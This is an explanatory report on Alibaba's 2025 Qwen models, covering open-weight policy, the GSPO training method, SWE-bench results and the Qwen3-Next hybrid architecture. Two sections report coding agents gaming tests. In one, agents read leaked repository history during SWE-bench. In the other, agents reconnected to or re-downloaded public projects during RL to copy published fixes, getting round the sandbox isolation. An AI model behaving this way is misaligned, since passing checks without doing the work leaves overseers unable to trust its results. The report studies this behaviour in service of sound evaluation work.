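# Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, Qwen3-Next and Qwen3-Max: the 2025 releases and how they compared with Western models

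## What did Alibaba release in 2025, and why could nobody download the largest model?

Qwen is a family of language models from Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese e-commerce group Alibaba. Between July and September 2025, the Qwen team released three large models: Qwen3-Coder, for programming; Qwen3-Next, whose architecture makes it cheaper to run; and Qwen3-Max, the first Qwen model with more than a trillion parameters. Anyone could download the first two, but Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max on its own servers and offered it only through a chat app and a paid API.

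Alibaba launched a test version of Qwen in April 2023, under the name Tongyi Qianwen, and published the first downloadable model that August. Junyang Lin led the research and, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), was key to the release of open models from 2024 onwards. The team is part of Alibaba's cloud division, which rents out computers. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba's AI Arm Surges 34% Though Big Spending Hits Profit* (2025), the division's revenue grew 34% in the quarter to September 2025, while the group's net income halved. In a summary of that autumn's announcements, Alibaba (2025) counted 600 million downloads of Qwen and its visual series Wan together, and about 170,000 models that other developers had derived from them.

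Alibaba released the third generation, Qwen3, at the end of April 2025. It had six models of conventional design, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and two built as mixtures of experts. The team had trained them on about 36 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in 119 languages and dialects. According to Fortune (2025), Alibaba said at the time that all its Qwen3 models were open source. This was true of the April models, but from September it was no longer true of every model with the Qwen3 name.

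### Open weights, experts and active parameters

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that determine how it turns input text into output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with the necessary hardware can run, retrain or study the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps them private, and users send their text to the developer's app or to its API, a paid interface for other programs.

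Alibaba usually calls its open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. The European Open Source AI Index's *Qwen-Coder* entry records downloadable weights for Qwen3-Coder and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and sell the software without a fee. The reviewers found no account of the training data and only sparse training code. The only technical report they could list is the general Qwen3 report, which came out two months before Qwen3-Coder. So an outsider can run and retrain the model, but cannot check what it was trained on or rebuild it from scratch.

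All three 2025 releases are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. A conventional, or dense, model uses every parameter to process every token. In an MoE model, many layers contain parallel sub-networks called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, sends the token only to the few with the highest scores, and blends their outputs. An MoE model therefore has two sizes, its total parameter count and the smaller number active for any one token. The main Qwen3-Coder model, whose full name ends in 480B-A35B-Instruct, has 480 billion parameters in total and 35 billion active, or about 7%.

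The number of active parameters largely determines how much computation each token takes, while the total number determines how much memory the machine needs, because the router may select any expert for the next token. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3-Coder fills about 480 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer holds, and a trillion-parameter model would need about a terabyte. Most people who use an open model of this size use it through a company that hosts it.

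A model's context window is the largest amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Qwen3-Coder has a window of 256K (262,144) tokens, which users can extend to a million (Alibaba, 2025). Qwen3-Max-Preview, the trial version of Qwen3-Max, had a window of the same size before extension.

Score comparisons also depend on whether a model is an instruct model, which answers directly, or a thinking model, which first writes out a long chain of reasoning. This reasoning takes more computation and usually helps on hard problems. The April Qwen3 models could switch between the two modes. In July the team released separate instruct and thinking versions of the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-Max appeared in September only as an instruct model, and its thinking version was still in training.

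### The releases and what they cost

| Model | Released | Total / active parameters | Weights and licence | Price per million tokens, input / output | Technical report and training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480B-A35B) | July 2025 | 480B / 35B | Open, Apache 2.0 | Weights free; one host charged nothing in September 2025 | General Qwen3 report only; data unpublished |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 5 September 2025 | Over 1T / undisclosed | Closed, proprietary | $0.861 / $3.441 for prompts up to 32K tokens, rising to $2.151 / $8.602 above 128K | No report of its own; data unpublished |
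| Qwen3-Next (80B-A3B) | September 2025 | 80B / 3B | Open, Apache 2.0 | Weights free | No report of its own at launch; data unpublished |
| Qwen3-Max | 24 September 2025 | Over 1T / undisclosed | Closed, proprietary | $1.20 / $6.00 in Singapore; $0.861 / $3.441 in Beijing | No report of its own; data unpublished |

VentureBeat took the preview's prices from Alibaba Cloud's documentation. The price per token had three tiers based on prompt length, with the highest two and a half times the lowest. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)*, a newsletter article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, gave the finished model's prices. The Beijing price matched the preview's lowest tier, and customers of the Singapore data centre paid about 40% more than that for input and about 75% more for output.

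Qwen3-Coder had no single price because any company could host it. In *Qwen Goes to the Max*, McGuinness (2025) found it free that September on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and noted that Amazon's cloud had also begun to carry Qwen models. He found two ways to use the finished Qwen3-Max, through Qwen Chat and through Alibaba Cloud.

### The Apsara Conference

Alibaba presented Qwen3-Max on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, its cloud division's annual event in Hangzhou. The model was the main announcement, but the event was more broadly about spending. In February Alibaba (2025) had pledged at least RMB 380 billion, about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on both in the previous decade. Eddie Wu, who runs both the group and its cloud division, told the conference that this plan was under way "with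 more to follow", but did not say how much more. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Butler (2025) reported in *Tech giant Alibaba sees shares rise after CEO pledges AI spending lift* that the shares rose around 9% in Hong Kong that afternoon.

Most of Wu's speech was about artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he meant a system that surpasses human intelligence and improves itself. He said artificial general intelligence, with cognitive abilities like a human's, was inevitable and only a beginning. He described three stages of development. In the first, models learn from the written record of humanity. In the second, where he placed the present, they use tools and act on people's behalf. He called the ability to write code the critical factor if agents are to take on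 longer and more complex work. In the third, models surpass humans. Wu said they would need raw data from the physical world instead of human summaries of it, and would need to learn by themselves by building their own training infrastructure, improving their own data pipelines and upgrading their own architectures. He said Alibaba was optimistic about how people would live with such systems, and he did not mention any dangers of self-improvement.

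In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, a guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Afra called this the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Introducing the essay, the newsletter's editor found Wu sincere but thought the stock market was the better explanation, since investors were rewarding companies that promised to spend heavily on AI. The editor added that Alibaba's budget was the biggest in China but small compared with those of the American cloud companies.

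In the speech, Wu said he expected large models to become the next operating system, and that Qwen had therefore chosen openness, to be the "Android" of the AI era. He thought open models would create far more value than closed ones. He also expected the models to run on a handful of giant clouds, perhaps five or six in the world, including Alibaba's. Together, these claims suggest a plan to give the models away and sell the computing. But Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba launched that day, was closed. Geopolitechs mistakenly called it Alibaba's largest open-source model in its introduction to the transcript.

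### Why Qwen3-Max stayed closed

Alibaba gave no reason for withholding Qwen3-Max's weights. Alibaba Cloud's launch post, *Qwen3-Max*, listed the API and Qwen Chat as the ways to use the model and did not mention the weights. Some observers had thought the restriction was temporary. VentureBeat wrote that the preview was not "yet" available under an open-source licence. But Alibaba released the finished version on the same terms nineteen days after the preview.

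Alibaba had already withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025, while releasing those of its small and mid-sized models. DeepLearning.AI described closed weights as usual for Max models but unusual for Qwen as a whole. The September release differed because Qwen3-Max carried the name of a generation that Alibaba had advertised as entirely open.

The available explanations come from other people, date from 2026 and concern later models. In the Financial Times' *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, a person familiar with the company's strategy complained that Lin's team had cared too much about benchmark rankings and about open source, which "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Ding's Bloomberg report of April 2026, *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*, linked the closed models to a wish to earn money from AI while fierce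 competition weakened the e-commerce business. In *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, DeepLearning.AI similarly interpreted the shift as putting revenue from the top models ahead of the widest possible use.

This is plausible for Qwen3-Max as well. Alibaba had no claim on the income when OpenRouter's hosts served Qwen3-Coder, but it charged for every paid request to Qwen3-Max. This is still an inference from incentives, because nobody has produced a statement from 2025 in which Alibaba makes the argument about this model.

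Alibaba Cloud did explain why it withheld the weights of Qwen3.5-Omni in spring 2026. The model handles text, sound, images and video, and its predecessor had been open. The company pointed to download figures showing that the Omni series was less popular with developers, Digital Today reported, citing the South China Morning Post. That reason cannot apply to Qwen3-Max, because no earlier model in the Max line had been downloadable and so there were no download figures.

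### One exception in August 2026

Alibaba kept more of its models closed in 2026, though the trend later eased. Lin stepped down in March, after pressure from senior management over the resources that open models consumed, according to the Financial Times. At the start of April, Alibaba released three closed models in three days, including Qwen3.5-Omni. Qwen3.7-Max followed in May, and this time the company didn't disclose even the parameter count. DeepLearning.AI wrote of a "shift from open to closed models", which describes the Omni series better than the Max line, because the Max models had never been open.

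On 3 August Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active, and promised to release the weights the following week. It released them on 12 August, the first time it had done so for a Max model. DeepLearning.AI's *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes the release's limits. The downloadable version handled only text and lacked the paid version's full million-token context window. A licence Alibaba wrote for the model required companies with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to credit it. Anyone who earned over $50 million a year by hosting the model or building a coding assistant on it needed a separate agreement. That requirement covers the kind of host that had served Qwen3-Coder without paying Alibaba, which gives some support to the view that concerns about revenue had kept Alibaba from releasing Max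 weights earlier.

Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributed the company's decision to open its Max model to the example of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers, who had won market share with cheap open models, and to a wish for influence over the software that AI agents run on. Competition probably determined the timing, as the Beijing company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, a larger open model with better scores, days before Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July. Alibaba's open models had a wide reach. The company told Fortune (2026) that they had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while the model library Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026.

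Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba launched the model on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights closed. Stan contrasted this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model with open weights. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, the same as its predecessor, and costs a quarter less, at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. Alibaba said it had removed training data that would improve the model's skill at cyberattacks. Safety could be a reason to keep the weights closed, since nobody can recall a file once it is public, but Stan does not report that Alibaba gave this reason. A Korean summary of the launch post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), found that the post promised smaller open models but did not mention releasing the Max weights.

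Alibaba kept the promise on 4 December by releasing Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters (about 3 billion active) that anyone may download and use commercially under Apache 2.0, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026). Faisal's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model* (2026) noted that Qwen4-Max was still available only through Alibaba's cloud that day.

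## How was Qwen3-Coder trained to do a programmer's work, and did it succeed?

Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder in July 2025 for agentic coding, in which a model plans a change to a program, edits files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many turns. At launch, Qwen called it "comparable to Claude Sonnet 4", a model from the American company Anthropic. Outside testers measured a score within a few points of Alibaba's on the usual benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, but the model solved just over a third of a small set of newer tasks.

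### From 7.5 trillion tokens to 20,000 environments

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen3-Coder on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, and included the rest to preserve general and mathematical ability. The team intended the long context window for whole repositories (a project's files and the history of their changes) and pull requests (proposed changes to a project).

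Much of the raw data was noisy, so the team used its previous coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, to clean and rewrite it. Alibaba published no measurement of how much this helped, but the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar step for a smaller successor. Rewriting web documents raised the score on EvalPlus, a test of short Python functions, from 54.4 to 63.1, and on MultiPL-E, which covers many programming languages, from 36.0 to 48.4. The gain was under two points on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does.

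The team next used reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model toward attempts that scored well. Code suits this method because a computer can test the answer without a human judge. Qwen described such tasks as "hard to solve, easy to verify". Other developers had concentrated on competition puzzles, but the team used a wider range of everyday programming tasks and automatically generated extra test cases for them. It reported, without giving figures, that the model's code ran correctly more often and that other skills improved too.

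The first round of RL used tasks with a single answer. A programmer fixing a bug in a large project has to find the relevant files, try something, read the error message and try again. To train the model for this kind of work, the team added a second round of RL over many turns. Each attempt needs its own environment, an isolated copy of a project where the agent can run commands. The team built a system on Alibaba Cloud that ran 20,000 of these environments in parallel. The announcement ended with plans for further work, including research into whether the coding agent could improve itself.

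The finished model has 160 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, according to Qwen's model card. It works only in instruct mode.

Alibaba also released Qwen Code, a free command-line program that lets developers give the model tasks in ordinary language. The team adapted it from Google's Gemini CLI, changing the prompts and the format in which the model calls tools. Google's licence allowed this, according to Willison. Developers could also use Qwen3-Coder inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, by directing its requests to Alibaba's servers. Alibaba charged $1 to $6 per million input tokens and $5 to $60 per million output tokens, depending on the length of the input, according to *Qwen3's Agentic Advance*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Long agent runs would fall into the more expensive tiers because they send a growing history back to the model at every turn.

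### Group Sequence Policy Optimization

RL on large mixture-of-experts models is unstable, and a run can collapse irreversibly. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, July 2025) presented the Qwen team's answer, GSPO, which modifies an earlier method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

In both methods, the model writes several responses to the same question. Each response's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. To save time, trainers generate a large batch of responses, split it into parts, and update the model after each part. After the first update, the remaining responses come from a slightly older version of the model than the one being trained.

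GRPO corrects for this separately for each token. It divides the token's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and weights the token's influence by this ratio. If the ratio moves too far from 1 in the direction training is pushing it, a rule called clipping removes the token from the update.

Zheng and colleagues argued that this correction is unsound. Such ratios are valid as an average over many samples, but each position in a response has only one token, so the ratios add noise that builds up over long responses. Mixture-of-experts models make the problem worse. In the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response changed after a single update. A token's probability can then jump because different experts computed it, even if the model has learned nothing about that token. The team had previously handled this with Routing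 Replay, which records the old choice of experts and forces the new model to reuse it. That took extra memory and communication, and limited what the model could learn.

GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

ratio = (new probability of the response / old probability of the response)^(1/length)

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so this is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose a response has four tokens with ratios of 1.3, 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. Their product is 1.0296, and its fourth root is about 1.007. GSPO gives all four tokens the same weight, while GRPO would give each a different one. Taking the root also makes long and short responses comparable. If every token of a 10,000-token response became 0.1% more likely, the product would be about 22,000, but the root would be only 1.001.

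Because the averaged ratio moves so little, the team allowed it only a very narrow range, from 0.9997 to 1.0004. The example's ratio of 1.007 is above that range, so GSPO would leave the whole response out of that update if it was better than average. A worse-than-average response would still count, because only the lower limit applies to it.

The team compared the two methods on a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, using Routing Replay only for GRPO. For the same amount of computation, GSPO scored higher on competition mathematics and programming, even though it discarded about a hundred times the share of tokens that GRPO did. The team took this as evidence that GRPO's token-level signal was mostly noise.

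The paper credits GSPO with improvements in "the latest Qwen3 models" and does not name Qwen3-Coder. It describes a variant for RL over many turns, the kind of training Qwen3-Coder received. *Qwen3's Agentic Advance* lists Qwen3-Coder among the models trained with GSPO, but also lists its training methods as undisclosed. The team probably used GSPO for Qwen3-Coder, since it published the method in the same month it released the model, but Alibaba's announcement does not confirm this.

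Later work has cast doubt on the explanation for why GSPO works. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO and with a version that did not weight responses by the ratio. The learning curves mostly overlapped. Both versions still used the ratio to decide which responses to clip, so clipping seems to account for GSPO's benefit. The clipping range is so narrow that most responses that survive it have a ratio very close to 1, and multiplying by that ratio changes little. Yao and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba, called the result preliminary.

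The Qwen team returned to token-level ratios within months. In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (December 2025) showed mathematically that a token-level objective is a good approximation as long as the old and new models stay close. In experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, they found both clipping and Routing Replay essential once they split batches into parts. They did not test clipping of whole responses, so their results do not refute the claim that GSPO can do without Routing Replay. Researchers are still refining Routing Replay. *PR2* (2026) proposes predicting how the choice of experts will change, because recorded choices become outdated after a few updates.

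### Scores beside Claude Sonnet 4, and on newer tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a change. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the change succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still pass.

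The score depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, and on how many turns the agent may take. Alibaba ran the models in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, with a limit of 100 turns. Qwen3-Coder solved 67% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68%, and Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI, solved 65.4%. Alibaba also reported a score of 37.5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, according to C# Corner's *Qwen3 Coder Agentic Coding in the World*. Qwen3-Coder beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the 13 agent benchmarks that Alibaba published, so "comparable" was a fair description on Alibaba's own figures.

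Two outside groups repeated the SWE-bench Verified test. *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, from the cloud company Nebius, reports a run that used the same scaffold but left out 16 tasks that Nebius could not run reliably. Nebius also tried 49 tasks collected in September 2025, after all the models in its comparison had finished training. *Inference and Verification*, from the agent framework Uni-Agent, reports the other run.

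| Tester | Tasks | Turn limit | Solved by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 67.0% |
| Nebius | SWE-bench Verified, 484 tasks | 100 | 64.7% |
| Nebius | SWE-bench Verified, 484 tasks | 500 | 66.5% |
| Uni-Agent | SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 64.2% |
| Nebius | 49 tasks from September 2025 | 100 | 36.3% |
| Nebius | 49 tasks from September 2025 | 500 | 35.5% |

The outside scores on SWE-bench Verified are slightly lower than Alibaba's, but close enough to support its claim. The fall to about 36% on new tasks is harder to interpret. The model may have memorised answers to the older tasks, or the new tasks may simply be harder. GLM-4.5, an open model from another Chinese company, fell just as steeply, from 64.4% to 33.8%. The new set also has only 49 tasks, so chance in their selection alone could move the result by about seven points either way. Nebius tested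 no Western model, so its figures don't show how Claude Sonnet 4 would have done on the new tasks.

Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B* compares the model with other Western models, all closed and from June and July 2025. Qwen3-Coder scored 27% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the same as xAI's model and six points below Google's. This is a later version of the benchmark, and its scores are not comparable with Alibaba's 37.5. On WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, Qwen3-Coder scored 41%, behind xAI at 46%, Google at 54% and OpenAI at 58%. The best scores that Epoch AI lists have since risen to 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 94% on WeirdML.

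### Why SWE-bench Verified scores need care

Nebius, which makes SWE-rebench, a collection of newer tasks, points out that the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified have been public since the end of 2023. Any model trained later may have seen both the problems and their solutions. Nebius also complains that developers use different scaffolds, so a published score reflects the surrounding software as well as the model. Codesota's *Qwen3-Coder 480B A35B*, for example, lists a score of 69.6% for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified without stating the scaffold or turn limit.

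In 2025 it emerged that some agents had found the answers during the test. Each task contains a copy of a project from before the fix, but the copies still held parts of the project's later history, including the fix. Some agents searched that history and read the solution. The benchmark's maintainers called it an ordinary bug in the code that was supposed to hide the later changes, and repaired it. They noted that only recent models seemed to have taken advantage of it, perhaps because RL had taught them to. Alibaba did not mention any protection against this in its July announcement, so Qwen3-Coder may have passed some tasks the same way.

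In February 2026 OpenAI judged that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors, so the one-point gap Alibaba found between Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet 4 means very little.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than a programmer's colleagues would apply. *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found that maintainers of open-source projects would have turned down many AI-written changes that passed. METR paid the maintainers to review the AI's changes and, for comparison, the original human fixes. It tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI and none from Alibaba, but the scoring rule is the same for every model,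 so Qwen3-Coder's score probably overstates its usefulness too.

### Qwen3-Coder-Next and the published fixes

Because Qwen3-Coder's weights were open, anyone could record its attempts at programming tasks and use them to train other models. Nebius recorded 67,074 of Qwen3-Coder's attempts to fix real bugs and trained a general 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the successful ones. With a limit of 100 turns, that model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 25.2% to 49.7%. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* is a larger collection of the same kind, with 258,134 attempts.

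The Qwen team did the same for Qwen3-Coder-Next, released in 2026. It has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and uses the Qwen3-Next architecture. To create its training data, the team used the 480B model to rewrite web pages, write questions and answers, and work through programming tasks in six scaffolds. The team kept only the successful runs.

The team also built far more tasks than before, each with automated tests. Cao and colleagues list 807,693 tasks drawn from real pull requests in about 53,000 repositories. Another 851,898 came from bugs the team planted in working code. The team kept a bug only if the existing tests failed with it in place and passed once it was removed.

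The variety of the training data mattered as well as the quantity. What the model learned in one scaffold carried over poorly to others, and it scored higher on SWE-bench Verified when the same amount of data included more tool-calling formats.

The results, with a limit of 300 turns, were as follows:

| SWE-bench Verified scaffold | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Agent | 70.6% | 78.2% |
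| MiniSWE-Agent | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| OpenHands | 71.3% | 79.0% |

Uni-Agent measured 67.6% for the new model and 64.2% for its teacher, which has almost twelve times as many active parameters and was allowed more turns. The extra training on tasks had made up for the new model's much smaller size. It trailed Anthropic's best model by more on harder tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 34.2% and 36.2% in two versions of one scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 58.4% and 57.3%. The team acknowledged that its model still lagged on large and complex software projects.

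RL also taught the agents to cheat. The team knew about the leaked history in SWE-bench and had removed later changes and links to the online originals from its training environments. Later in training, the agents got around this by reconnecting their copies to the public versions of the projects, or downloading those versions again, and looking up the published fix. This is reward hacking, because the agents earned their reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. Cao and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported this behaviour before.

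Cutting off the internet would have stopped the cheating, but agents also need a connection to install software and read documentation. The team instead wrote a rule that blocks attempts to fetch material from a code repository and sends the agent a message that the action is forbidden. After reading runs by hand, the team reported that the cheating had effectively disappeared, but it did not say how many runs it read. A rule that looks for particular patterns can also miss methods the team did not think of. For the benchmark scores, the team describes only the standard protections, which had proved too weak in training, and does not say whether the new rule was active.

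With the rule in place, performance kept improving during RL, and the average number of turns per task rose from 50 to 130. The team saw this as a new ability to carry out long tasks. More turns also make each task slower and more expensive, and the team listed as a weakness that the model may need many turns on some complex tasks.

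## How does Qwen3-Next do more with less computation?

An agent that works through 130 turns builds up a long history, and standard language models need a lot of computation to process long texts. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, reduces this computation in two main ways. Three quarters of its layers use a fixed-size memory instead of standard attention, and each token passes through only about 2% of the experts. Alibaba said that the model matched the dense Qwen3-32B with less than a tenth of the training computation. That comparison overstates Qwen3-Next's advantage, but the model is much faster on long texts.

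### The cost of standard attention

For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values. A text twice as long has twice as many tokens, and each is compared with about twice as many earlier tokens, so the work grows with the square of the length.

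A model writes one token at a time. It stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with every token, and the processor has to read all of it to produce the next token.

### Gated DeltaNet, step by step

Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, described a layer that replaces the growing cache with a matrix, S, whose size never changes. After each token, the layer updates the matrix:

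S_t = a_t S_(t-1) (I - b_t k_t k_t^T) + b_t v_t k_t^T

Here k_t and v_t are the token's key and value, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The layer computes a_t and b_t, two numbers between 0 and 1, from the token. It reads the memory by multiplying the memory matrix by the query.

The last term, b_t v_t k_t^T, writes the new value under its key with strength b_t. The simplest linear attention does nothing else, so new values are added to old ones and a lookup returns a mixture. The term in brackets corrects this by removing a share b_t of what the memory already holds under the same key. The factor a_t controls how much of the old memory is kept, from nearly all of it when a_t is near 1 to almost none when it is near 0. A low value helps when the text changes subject.

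Because the keys have length 1, multiplying the update by k_t gives the value now stored under that key:

stored value = a_t (1 - b_t) × old value + b_t × new value

Suppose the old value is 10, the new value is 20, a_t is 0.9 and b_t is 0.5. The memory now holds 4.5 + 10 = 14.5 under k_t. A value of 10 under an unrelated key (one at right angles to k_t) falls only to 9, because the correction does not affect it.

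Each update takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, so the total grows in proportion to length. Yang and colleagues also rearranged the calculation so that a graphics processor (GPU) can process chunks of tokens in parallel during training, instead of one token at a time.

They compared the layer with its predecessors DeltaNet, which lacks the forgetting mechanism, and Mamba2, which lacks the correction mechanism. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was asked to recall one item planted in a long text. The scores are percentages.

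| Planted item | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in repetitive text, 8K tokens | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| Number in essays, 4K tokens | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| Long random identifier in essays, 4K tokens | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

Forgetting hurt the model on the repetitive text, where it had little else to store. On real essays, a model that couldn't forget filled its memory with irrelevant material.

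### Why 12 layers keep standard attention

Gated DeltaNet's score for finding a number hidden in essays fell from 92.2% at 4K tokens to 29.6% at 8K. It stores keys and values in a matrix of fixed size. In Qwen3-Next the keys have 128 dimensions, so each matrix can hold at most 128 keys at right angles to one another, and beyond that the stored items start to interfere. Standard attention stores every token's key and value separately, so it can look up a specific one.

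Yang and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested recall on real documents. Gated DeltaNet averaged 30.6% and a standard transformer 37.0%, while two hybrids with some attention layers reached 39.0% and 40.1%. *Chimera* (2026), a report on image-generating models that use a similar mix, gives theoretical support for hybrids. It reports that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, alternating the two kinds of layer can solve formal problems that neither kind solves alone. The linear layers track a changing state and the attention layers supply recall.

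Qwen3-Next has 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers, arranged in 12 blocks that each contain three of the former and one of the latter. Alibaba Cloud said in its announcement, *Qwen3-Next*, that this 3:1 mix consistently beat models with only one kind of layer, but it gave no figures.

The memory saving follows from the dimensions on Qwen's model card. Each attention layer has two key-value heads of size 256. For each token, the layer stores one key and one value per head, which is 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 numbers, or 2 KiB at 2 bytes each.

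| | Per token | At 262,144 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 12 attention layers, as in Qwen3-Next | 24 KiB | 6 GiB |
| 48 attention layers of the same size | 96 KiB | 24 GiB |

The 36 Gated DeltaNet layers add a fixed amount of memory. Each has 32 matrices of 128 by 128 numbers, so together they take about 36 MiB at the same precision. Standard attention in those layers would exceed that after 512 tokens. The mix of layers reduces the computation that grows with the square of the text's length, but the remaining 12 attention layers still require some.

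### The output gate and stable training

Attention weights have to add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. Much of the weight then lands on the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study mostly by the Qwen team. In an ordinary model, 46.7% of the weight went to the first token. They added a gate that multiplies the attention layer's output by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token, so the layer can suppress output that isn't useful. With the gate, the first token's share fell to 4.8%.

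The gate added less than 2% to running time. It raised a 15-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8 to 60.8. It also made training more robust. When the team raised the learning rate (the size of each training step) in a smaller model, the ungated version failed to train, while the gated version improved slightly. Qwen3-Next uses this gate in its 12 attention layers.

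The team made several smaller changes to keep training stable. In Qwen3, some of the weights that rescale signals inside the model had grown abnormally large, so Qwen3-Next's training pulls such weights back toward a normal value. The team also adjusted the router's starting parameters so that every expert was equally likely to be chosen early in training. For reinforcement learning, it used GSPO, the method that averages probability ratios over a whole response. In the thinking variant's model card, Qwen credits GSPO with making reinforcement learning stable on this architecture.

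### More experts, and several tokens at a time

The largest Qwen3 models of April 2025 had 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and used 8 (6.3%) for each token. Qwen3-Next has 512 experts per layer, and its router picks 10 (2.0%) for each token. One further expert, the shared expert, processes every token. The model uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token. Alibaba Cloud reported that adding experts while keeping the number in use fixed steadily improved the model's predictions in training, as long as the router spread the work evenly.

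The extra experts take up memory. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3-Next needs about 80 gigabytes before it processes any text. Qwen's example commands spread the model over four GPUs, so data has to travel between them. NVIDIA's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture* describes this communication as a major influence on speed, though the article also promotes NVIDIA's own fast links.

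Alibaba also trained Qwen3-Next to predict several tokens ahead, which is called multi-token prediction. A small extra module drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the drafted tokens that come before the first one it rejects, so the text is as good as if it had written each token separately. The gain depends on how many drafted tokens the model accepts. Alibaba Cloud claimed a high acceptance rate but gave no number. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) measured an average of 3.3 tokens per check for that model, a successor to Qwen3-Next.

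The additional training task, multi-token prediction, may also improve the model itself. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company MiniMax, reports that it raised a small model's score on competition mathematics from 19.6 to 21.3 and left its general knowledge score unchanged.

### How much did it save?

Alibaba's headline claim was that Qwen3-Next was a better model than Qwen3-32B and took only 9.3% as much computation to train. Qwen3-32B is dense, so it uses about ten times as many parameters for each token as Qwen3-Next. It also trained on 36 trillion tokens, while Qwen3-Next trained on a 15-trillion-token sample of the same data. Based on those two differences alone, the figure would be about 4%.

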